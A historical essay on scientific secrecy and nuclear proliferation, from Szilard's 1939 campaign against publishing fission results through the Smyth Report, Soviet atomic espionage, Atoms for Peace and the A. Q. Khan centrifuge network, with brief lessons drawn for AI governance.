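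In 1935 Szilard also suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he was then considering, and they suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

The idea stayed obscure mostly because hardly anyone else was looking for it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, names only one other person who had it before 1939, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission, and the news soon reached physicists everywhere. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw within about a week that fission might sustain a chain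 reaction.

The one useful secret left was whether fission releases neutrons, and how many. Only two groups were doing the experiment that could settle this, Joliot-Curie's in Paris and the one around Fermi and Szilard at Columbia University in New York. When Szilard urged Fermi to keep the work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

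On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris but did not mention secrecy. No cable had arrived by March, when the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for withholding the papers. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision.

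Szilard still thought a pact was worth trying after the French note appeared, because nobody had published the number of neutrons released per fission. His friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan that addressed scientists' fear of losing credit. They would submit papers to journals as usual to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that physicists could keep important results from military experts.

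Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, he might lose funding for his work on nuclear power. He and his colleagues also thought that private manuscripts would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Because of a journalist's mistake, an American press release had also described the French result as confirming earlier work in Washington, so from Paris it looked as though the main facts were already leaking out in America. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was higher than the true figure of about 2.5.

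Because of the paper, the British physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government, and three German physicists wrote to the authorities in Berlin, who held a secret meeting on fission within days. Weart thinks the news may also have prompted Soviet scientists to write to their Academy. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Szilard, the publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

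Publication clearly affected when those programmes started, but it is harder to say whether they would have started much later without it. The experiment was difficult, and few laboratories had the equipment or the interest. However, the discovery of fission was public, and several people had seen its implications within weeks. A successful pact might have delayed the programmes by some months, perhaps a year.

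Joliot-Curie's publication was a release, since the results were his to publish. Nobody controlled fission research as a whole, so the pact needed everyone's consent and a single refusal ended it. Ord connects such cases to what Bostrom and two co-authors call the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, even if most of the others think the action harmful. Bostrom and his co-authors propose pooling judgements or voting, which Fermi accepted in New York but Joliot-Curie did not in Paris.

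### Silence by committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while Americans and Soviets kept publishing. A letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, but it did little. In April 1940 its only proposal for secrecy was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

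Szilard had already begun holding back papers one at a time. In February he sent the *Physical Review* calculations suggesting that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked it to delay printing them. He also used the paper as leverage, with Einstein warning officials that it would be published in due course if the government was not interested. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors could produce a new element, later named plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Szilard saw, as Turner had not, that this was a promising route to a bomb, and Turner agreed to hold the paper back.

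The next month the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, describing the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had not seen the connection with fission, but others had, and protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who chaired a new subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, was already organising a more systematic review. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

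Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, more than a year before the United States entered the war and without any government participation. The plan resembled Szilard's of 1939, but the circumstances were more favorable. France was falling, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Nearly all important American physics papers also went through one journal, so Breit did not need a promise from every laboratory. Sandberg found a similar single point of decision in many successful restrictions.

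The best-known benefit of the silence concerns graphite, a form of carbon. Reactors that run on natural uranium need a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, also asked him to. Later in 1940 German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their supply in Norway. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

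Ord is less sure, pointing out that Soviet scientists published an accurate measurement for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and the Germans apparently did not notice. A paper with Fermi's name on it would have been harder to miss. But even with graphite, Germany would have been far from a bomb. The Nazis had driven out many of Germany's best physicists, and *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken beliefs about arms races, stresses that they decided against a full-scale bomb project. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

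Withholding Turner's paper did even less to hold back Germany, where scientists had the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, only two months after the Americans. The British had it by early 1941. Soviet scientists learned of it from spies in 1943, almost three years after a leading journal printed McMillan and Abelson's 1940 letter, which strongly hinted at it. Even after a result is published, outsiders have to find it and see why it matters.

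### What the missing papers revealed

Foreign readers could also notice what the journals had stopped printing. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron, and no American responded. Igor Golovin, an insider in the Soviet programme, later said that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. His remark is third-hand, as the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books takes it from a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

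Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, tells a more famous story about Flerov himself, who was serving in the army by 1942. He came across recent foreign journals, found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume research and build one. The Nuclear Museum also dates his letters to Stalin and the physicist Igor Kurchatov to 1942. Ord puts the Soviet inference earlier, in 1940, when the names of prominent scientists began to vanish from journals.

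The inference was correct, but it probably did little to speed up the Soviet bomb, because the Kremlin had better evidence. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave the Soviets a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit secret reports of this kind with overturning the assumption that fission weapons were a long way off. According to the Wilson Center, Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 because of both his scientists and his spies.

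Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided giving this hint. Well-known physicists would have had to keep publishing about something else while working full time on the bomb.

### An official history

The leaders of the Manhattan Project began planning what to tell the public well before they had a bomb. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, discussed a report with colleagues in autumn 1943, and in March 1944 the project's leaders asked him to write it. In his 1962 essay *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, he recalls that nobody knew whether the report would ever be published. He first aimed for a complete draft. The leaders then set rules for what it could include, and the physicist Richard Tolman checked the final draft against these rules, paragraph by paragraph.

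President Truman decided to release the report on the advice of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and others. It came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, though some accounts say the 11th. Smyth had meant to call it *Atomic Bombs*. The printers left that title off because it would have given away the secret before Hiroshima, and officials planned to stamp it on at the last moment. In the rush, hardly anybody did, so the subtitle became the title.

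*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) follows the drafts of the chapter on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In February 1945 Smyth sent a draft to Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, having already left out nearly all the numerical constants. By April the reviewers had also told him to remove the ordnance work, or the engineering of the weapon itself. Groves wanted the metallurgy and much of the chemistry removed too, because he thought average scientists would find this work very hard to do without materials they could not get. Smyth was not entirely sure how to apply this test, but basic nuclear physics could stay.

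When Oppenheimer finally replied, most of his corrections concerned material that the censors later cut. The published chapter contained a short administrative history and an elementary discussion of the physics, and its coverage mostly ended in April 1943. The plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State had used a fifth of the project's resources but got only two paragraphs in the whole report. For years, chemists and metallurgists wrote Smyth angry letters about being left out of the official history.

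Groves did want to add more names, because he feared that scientists who felt cheated of credit would try to claim it after the war and reveal secrets in doing so. Like Breit's promise to print papers with their original dates, naming scientists gave them credit without letting them decide when to publish.

### How publishing protected the remaining secrets

Smyth wrote in the report's preface that citizens could make wise decisions about national policy only if they were informed. Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more than the report contained would face severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

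Both men were serious, and the report served both purposes. Around half a million people had worked on the project at some point, and many were about to go home. Reporters would question them, and former workers had no clear way to know what was still secret. If officials said nothing, the story would come out piecemeal, outside the government's control. Once the report was out, workers could safely repeat anything in it, and prosecutors could treat anything beyond it as a violation. Historian Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's post, calls this a baseline for what former workers could say.

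Smyth recalled with some amusement that the report had support from both those who wanted to tell the public as much as possible and those who wanted to tell it as little as possible. The security officials reasoned that total secrecy was impossible with so many participants and such spectacular results, and that a fairly generous official account would help stop unofficial ones. Smyth thought events had proved them right.

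The Smyth Report is therefore a poor example of a government giving away the bomb. The government released some principles and much general history, partly to prevent leaks of designs and engineering. Such a policy can work only if outsiders cannot easily work out the withheld information from what was released, and Groves's critics doubted that this condition held.

### Did it help the Soviets?

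Wellerstein notes that Szilard, an early critic of the report, was attacking it in public by September 1945, mainly as a way of criticising Groves. The argument within the federal government continued through the late 1940s. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, says the two sides disagreed about what would help a country build a bomb. Groves worried about the most advanced technical secrets. His opponents thought that even without those secrets, an outline of the American programme would save a rival time by showing how big the effort had been and which approaches had looked promising.

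Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. Soviet officials used the report as a general guide to separating uranium isotopes and as a checklist of problems to solve. It also served as a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers whom the Soviet state drafted into the project.

Ord thinks that most countries trying to build a bomb could have learned a lot from the report, but that the Soviets gained little because their spies had already told them much of what it contained. In his view, it mainly confirmed intelligence they did not fully trust. The report could still have been useful to them because it was public and could be given to thousands of engineers. Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet programme, could study stolen documents, but the secret police would hardly have handed them out that widely.

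Ord also describes an embarrassing mistake. The censors accidentally left a sentence about a technical problem in the first release. They removed it from the next one, but within a few months Soviet readers had compared the two versions sentence by sentence and noticed the deletion, which revealed that the sentence was important.

In 1962, Smyth thought that the discovery of Soviet spies had removed any doubt about his report. This is a fairly good argument about the report's effects. Judged by the lead-time rule, publication reduced the lead over the Soviets only a little, because much of the material had already leaked to them. But it is a weaker defence of the decision to publish, since neither Groves nor his critics knew the extent of the spying in August 1945. The argument also doesn't apply to countries without good spies.

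Smyth thought the report also had large benefits. Informed public debate helped Congress create a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and allowed a worldwide discussion of international control, although the American plan for such control failed. He found it hard to see how these debates could have happened with less information. Smyth was not a neutral witness, but opponents of the report would need to explain how voters and legislators could have judged atomic policy without something like it.

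### Why the Soviets had a bomb in 1949

Soviet scientists already had published research and their own expertise to build on. In February 1941 the physicist V. A. Maslov wrote in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* that recent research, most of which had appeared abroad, pointed to a possible chain reaction. Smyth similarly held that scientists everywhere had known the basic principles before the American project began. The historian David Holloway adds that the Soviet Union had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, and that its scientists could use the stolen information so well because they were so advanced.

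A government that knew the principles behind the bomb still could not tell whether one was worth paying for. Ord compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays his bid and only the winner gets anything. A government had to decide how much to spend without knowing how much was enough, and if it spent too little, it would lose the money and have no weapon. News that somebody had succeeded removed most of this risk. Smyth called the fact that a bomb could be made "the great disclosure", and the United States had revealed it by bombing Hiroshima.

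Soviet behaviour supports this. In September 1944, after three years of intelligence reports, Kurchatov was still pleading with Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, for more backing. Beria did order more intelligence on foreign uranium work on 29 September, the date of Kurchatov's letter, according to *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (Merkulov, 1944). But according to Ord, the programme scaled up again immediately after Hiroshima. Spies had told Soviet leaders that a bomb was possible, but the explosion was much harder to dismiss as a mistake or a trick.

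Espionage mattered most for the bomb's design and the choice of route to building it. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had taken refuge in Britain, joined the British bomb programme in May 1941. He went to Los Alamos in August 1944 and stayed for two years, passing very detailed documents to the Soviets. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, approached the Soviets on his own initiative in 1944. He said the Soviet Union needed to know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. In all, spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material, though they made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees.

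Fuchs and Hall independently gave the Soviet Union the plutonium bomb's design. Having two sources was valuable because Soviet scientists feared that American counterintelligence might have planted false information, and the programme's leaders had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. The bomb they tested in 1949 was a copy of the American one.

The stolen design also weakened an attempt to control materials. By the end of the war the United States and Britain held about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that the Soviets' lower-grade ore was adequate for making plutonium but would have made a uranium bomb slower and more expensive to build. Because the Soviets knew the plutonium design worked, they could choose the cheaper route with confidence.

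Groves had guarded against spies, but preventing Soviet espionage was not his first concern. According to Wellerstein's later book, he worried that Congress would discover the project's enormous budget and cut off the money. The FBI and army intelligence, which shared responsibility for catching spies, disliked each other. The project also needed nearly every able physicist it could get, and many sympathised with the Soviet Union, which was then an ally.

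Foreign secrets would have been of little use to a government that could not or would not build the necessary industry and obtain uranium. Scientific work accounted for only about 8% of the cost of the American programme, while building facilities took two-thirds. The Soviet state had to make a comparable industrial effort in a country devastated by war. It also needed uranium, and Kurchatov thought that ore captured in Germany had brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year.

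### How much time did spying save?

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb program run from nothing to several years. The highest figure comes indirectly from American forecasts. Houghton, in a study of atomic intelligence, reports that the consensus among American officials and scientists put the earliest probable Soviet bomb in 1953, almost four years too late. Spying could explain part of this error, but the forecasters could also have underestimated Soviet science and industry, so the size of the error doesn't show how much time the spies saved.

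Holloway thought the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. That would have been between sixteen months and a little over three years later than they did, somewhat longer than Bostrom's "another year or two". The historian Richard Rhodes estimated a delay of two years, mainly because spies told the Soviets about plutonium in March 1943, and they would otherwise have learned about it only in August 1945. Gordin argued that whether the Soviets saved any time at all is an open question, because they had to check and adapt everything their spies gave them.

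| Source of the figure | Time saved | Evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American forecasts, in Houghton | Up to almost 4 years | The bomb came well before 1953 | Includes every other error in the forecast |
| Holloway | About 1.3–3.3 years | Strength of Soviet science before and during the war | A judgement, not a calculation |
| Rhodes | 2 years | The Soviets learned of the plutonium route 29 months early | The Soviet programme was small for most of those months |
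| Ord | 1–2 years | Reports what historians often estimate | Not an independent estimate |
| Gordin | Possibly none | The work of checking the stolen data | Checking is usually easier than inventing |

Rhodes gives the clearest reason for a specific estimate of the time saved, but knowing something 29 months early does not save 29 months if few people can act on it. Ord puts the Soviet effort in 1943 at about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Uranium was also scarce. If Soviet engineers were waiting for ore, a better design would not have let them finish much sooner, although it did help them make better use of the ore they had.

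Gordin is right that stolen data needs checking, but *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that scientists can usually check a design faster than they can produce one. So zero seems too low an estimate of the time that espionage saved. One to three years is a reasonable range, and the evidence does not justify a much narrower one.

Gordin conceded that spying "surely saved much uncertainty", and this may have mattered as much as the time it saved. Without the American design, the Soviets might have been unlucky and taken much longer. Smyth wrote in 1962 that a delay of a year or two no longer seemed very important. The Korean War is the best argument against that view. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that Soviet atomic weapons would deter American intervention. Even a short delay might have postponed the war or,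 less probably, prevented it.

A Soviet bomb was therefore inevitable by the early 1950s, and failed containment probably brought it forward by a year or more. The Smyth Report contributed less than either factor, at least in the Soviet case. The most important thing the United States gave away was the knowledge that a bomb works, which nobody could have kept secret once Truman had decided to use one in war.

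### Grace and Ord on the lessons

In a 2015 study, Grace asked whether Szilard deserves his reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and reducing the risk. MIRI, a research institute focused on the safety of advanced AI, commissioned the study to see whether the case holds lessons for AI. The AI Impacts project also lists Szilard's patent as an example of an early response to a novel danger. Grace found Szilard's predictions impressive. Szilard saw that a chain reaction was possible, that it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that these might matter in the conflict with Germany.

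Szilard's patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. His campaign against publication probably reduced the expected speed of Germany's nuclear programme, but that programme was failing anyway. The letter to Roosevelt led to a committee, which does not appear to have caused the American programme's later acceleration. MIRI cautions that nobody had independently checked these conclusions.

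Ord agrees about most of the facts but puts more weight on individuals. He thinks several people may have changed the date of a working bomb by as much as a year or more. One example is Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who flew from Britain to find out why the Americans had not responded to the MAUD report. Briggs had filed it away without showing it to his scientists, and Oliphant's visit led to the serious American effort. Ord also gives Szilard the largest role in getting the American government involved, and counts the secrecy of 1940 among Szilard's successes. MIRI's summary says the secrecy effort largely ended with Joliot-Curie's refusal. Weart's account supports Ord, since American physicists achieved nearly complete secrecy only in the year after that refusal.

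Some of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring different things. Grace asks how far Szilard reduced a particular danger, which was not much, because the German bomb was never close. Ord asks how far individuals changed events, for better or worse, and by that measure Fuchs counts too. *Are you really in a race?* goes further than Grace and treats Szilard as a warning, since his fear of a German bomb helped start a race that Germany dropped out of. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Ord thinks racing was still reasonable given what the scientists knew.

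Ord's main lesson about control is to expect spies to leak key ideas between about two months and two years after a breakthrough, even with security as strict as at Los Alamos. An AI company that planned to build powerful systems first and use its lead to make them safe might find that it had almost no lead, so he wants safety research to proceed alongside development. He concedes that only the Soviets spied this well, and that few later governments could recruit from communist circles as they did. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that nationalism, money or a belief in open-source software could motivate spies at AI companies.

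Ord's estimate of two months to two years applies to ideas. The Soviets learned of the plutonium route in 1943 and had the detailed design in 1945, but still needed four more years to build a bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* therefore predicts that stealing ideas will matter less if AI progress depends mainly on building larger systems, and more if it depends on a few insights that a spy can easily pass on.

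## Nuclear technology since 1953: shared reactors, stolen centrifuge designs and independent work

The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly on the bomb, but the United States still controlled much that other countries wanted, including reactor designs, enriched uranium and people with experience of both. After 1953, governments deliberately shared much of this for civilian use. A Pakistani metallurgist stole centrifuge designs, and several countries developed centrifuges with little outside help. Political scientists have counted many of these transfers and tested whether they led to weapons, so the evidence is more systematic than for printing or wartime espionage, but it still leaves some questions unsettled.

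### Secret from the moment of creation

In the spring of 1946 American officials were considering two ways to stop other countries from building bombs. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, a government study, proposed international control of the materials. Wellerstein stresses in *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on his blog Restricted Data, that this plan relied on physical control and explicitly not on secrecy. A congressional committee was also revising a bill on domestic control, and in April it added a severe secrecy clause. The international plan failed, but President Truman signed the bill in August as the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

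The Act moved atomic energy from the Army to a five-member civilian commission and kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, no earlier American statute had set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. The protected information, which the Act called Restricted Data, covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the material in them, and the use of that material to generate power, except for anything the commission cleared for publication.

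An ordinary military secret is classified only when an official decides that a document is sensitive, but Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, so people call it "born secret". According to Wikipedia's *Born secret*, the doctrine applies whether the American government or somebody else developed the technology. On a literal reading, the law treats independent rediscovery like a leak, so a physicist who worked out a protected fact without seeing a classified document would have no right to publish it. The law can restrain people in the United States, but it can't stop a physicist in another country from having the same idea.

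The Act also ended wartime cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. The British government began its own programme in January 1947 and tested a weapon in October 1952. Secrecy probably made the British programme slower and more expensive, but it kept a capable and determined country from building the bomb for only a few years.

### Atoms for Peace

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stated that nobody could yet say what civilian atomic energy would do to society. President Eisenhower was more confident by December 1953, when he proposed to the United Nations that governments share nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, an idea that became known as Atoms for Peace. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to permit more cooperation with other countries. In August 1955 scientists from more than seventy countries met in Geneva, where the nuclear powers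 presented a large amount of recently declassified reactor research.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to spread nuclear technology while discouraging its military use. Roehrlich argues in *Inspectors for Peace* that this apparently contradictory mandate gave the agency its legitimacy, because countries that wanted reactors had a reason to join. For its first decade, the agency was mainly a scientific and technical organisation. Inspections became more important with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

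Atoms for Peace was a selective release. The nuclear powers shared reactors, fuel, training and scientific papers, but generally not weapon designs. The most sensitive civilian technologies were enrichment, which raises the share of the useful isotope in uranium, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, because both can produce the material for a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes decades of American efforts to deny these technologies even to close partners. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main suppliers to stop selling them to countries that did not already have them, but the suppliers could not agree.

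American officials hoped that sharing would give them influence as well as goodwill. A 1957 National Security Council report argued that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverted material to weapons.

India's case showed how weak the early safeguards were. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked. In May 1974 India set off an explosive containing plutonium from this reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada soon ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the leading exporters set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions. In 1978 the United States began requiring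 inspection of all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The group adopted the same rule in 1992.

The Canadian reactor clearly made India's 1974 test easier, but it is harder to say how much sooner India had a bomb as a result. India had capable physicists and engineers, and China's first test in 1964 had given it a strong motive. India could probably have built a suitable reactor itself, though perhaps several years later.

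Suppliers could tighten the rules after 1974 because a power reactor needs fuel, spare parts and expert help for decades. The supplying government therefore keeps some leverage over the recipient, which someone who hands over a complete piece of software usually lacks.

### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether India's case was part of a pattern. He collected more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another peaceful nuclear help. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

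Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower category he calls sensitive assistance, which includes help designing or building weapons, significant quantities of weapons material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. In his data, six countries gave such help to twelve others, and he found it was an important determinant of proliferation. France, for example, gave Israel sensitive assistance from 1959 to 1965, and Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, dates Israel's first weapon to 1967 or earlier. China later gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs, according to Miller (2017), in *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Both transfers were also releases, each made in secret to one chosen partner.

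The year after Fuhrmann's article appeared, the same journal printed replies by Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), under the title *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's presence among the critics shows that people can agree that outside help matters and still disagree about which kind. If sensitive assistance contributes most to proliferation, a count of all agreements might partly reflect its effect, since a country that gets help with a reprocessing plant is likely to have signed ordinary agreements as well.

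It is also difficult to tell what caused what. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help, so the desire for weapons could lead to the agreements instead of the other way round. Suppliers are selective too, and Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found that strategic considerations explain who gets help much better than concern about proliferation does. Dangerous neighbours might lead a country to want a bomb and its friends to supply it with reactors, even if the reactors had no effect on its desire for a bomb.

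Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, studied power reactors, which generate electricity, instead of agreements. He recorded whether each country had one in each year from 1954 to 2000, and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. Countries with a reactor running or under construction began a weapons programme in 0.51% of the years, compared with 0.20% for the others. These percentages represent only about four and eleven new programmes, respectively. Counting only reactors already in operation reverses the difference, to 0.17% against 0.25%, and the 0.17% represents a single programme.

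Rich industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and also better able to build bombs, so Miller adjusted for income and industrial capacity. He used the broader definition, which includes reactors under construction. The odds of starting a weapons programme were then 40% higher for countries with reactors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. He ran nine such models, and the effect of reactors was not statistically significant in any of them.

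He also asked whether reactors helped countries that had already decided to pursue a bomb. Since 1954, four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without them. Counting North Korea as having an energy programme changes these figures to five of ten and two of seven.

| Study | What it measures | Data | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuhrmann | Agreements on peaceful nuclear help | More than 2,000 agreements, 1950–2000 | Recipients more likely to seek and get weapons |
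| Kroenig | Help with weapons, weapons material, enrichment or reprocessing | Six suppliers and twelve recipients | An important determinant of proliferation |
| Miller | Power reactors, running or under construction | 6,198 country-years, 1954–2000 | No significant effect on starting a weapons programme |

So few countries have started weapons programmes that failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. Miller acknowledges this problem, but replies that most of his estimates are small and negative, which would be unexpected if reactors greatly increased the danger. This seems right. His data don't rule out a moderate effect, but they make it unlikely that power reactors have been one of the main causes of proliferation. Twenty-eight countries had or began building a power reactor without ever pursuing a bomb. Argentina was the only country with a power reactor operating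 before its weapons programme began, and scholars doubt that it really wanted a bomb.

Miller's and Fuhrmann's results also conflict less than they appear to. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors, partly because the current policy debate is about power reactors and partly because many countries have a research reactor and nothing more. But the plutonium in India's 1974 test came from a research reactor, so his study doesn't cover the best-known misuse of civilian help. Both could be right if general nuclear training and research equipment make a weapons programme somewhat more likely while a power station adds little.

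Miller thinks nuclear power programmes do little to spread weapons because the political obstacles they create offset their technical benefits. The programmes are public, involve foreign companies and usually come with inspections, so foreign governments notice sooner if something is wrong. American intelligence underestimated Iraq's weapons programme in 1983 partly because analysts expected Iraq to need a foreign power reactor. Instead, Iraq hid its work and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War stopped it in 1991.

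A country that depends on imported fuel also has more to lose from sanctions. Thirty-one countries had operating nuclear power programmes when Miller was writing, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. He considers the threat of American sanctions an important reason why Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation may often subtly hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons.

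If Miller is right, the fear that reactor exports would spread the bomb helped prevent that outcome, because officials responded by attaching inspections and penalties to the exports. His findings are therefore evidence about supervised sharing, and do not support the idea that suppliers could safely have exported the same technology without conditions. He also worries that the controls will weaken as American companies lose business to foreign suppliers, since the United States will have less to withhold.

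### The centrifuge designs that left the Netherlands

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for a Dutch engineering company that served Urenco. Urenco was a British, Dutch and West German enterprise that enriched uranium for power stations using gas centrifuges, machines that separate isotopes by spinning. Khan had access to designs and to the plant. At the end of 1975 he took copies of centrifuge designs and information about the firms that made the components back to Pakistan without an export licence. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction on procedural grounds.

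The theft of the centrifuge designs was plainly a leak. The Dutch, British and German governments were guarding a commercial technology with military uses, but security at a contractor was looser than at a weapons laboratory.

Khan's list of companies may have been as useful as the drawings, because Pakistan could not make everything itself and a foreign company might sell it a component without knowing or much caring what it was for. Khan used these contacts to run the enrichment programme that gave Pakistan material for its bombs, and he later turned the same kind of purchasing network into a business selling to others. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

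The network's sales became public after Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya in October 2003. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him almost at once. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed. If they approved some of the sales, those were deliberate releases by Pakistan, even though it had obtained the designs through theft.

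The buyers had very different results. Libya paid for designs and equipment but never got a working enrichment plant. Iran first bought from the network in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. Money, politics and foreign pressure contributed to Libya's failure and Iran's delay, but so did the difficulty of making the machines work. The stolen technology was far more useful to a country with the engineers and commitment to use it.

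### Were export controls guarding the wrong thing?

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, an engineer and former science adviser at the State Department, examined twenty countries that worked on centrifuges and found that most had little need for foreign help. People usually cite the Khan affair as an argument for stricter controls on technology, but Kemp drew a different lesson from this wider history.

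Kemp argues that the basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and that the requirements for making a nuclear weapon have hardly changed since then, while engineering, machine tools and access to information have improved almost everywhere. A restriction that was a serious obstacle to a developing country in 1960 may therefore be a minor one now. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp thinks lack of access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. He counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, similar to those many developing countries could arguably find today.

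A centrifuge programme is also much harder to detect than a large reactor. Miller, citing Kemp, says most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. According to MIT News, Kemp concluded that present policies would not have stopped past programmes. He wants governments to rely less on controlling technology and return to institutions that address why countries want nuclear weapons.

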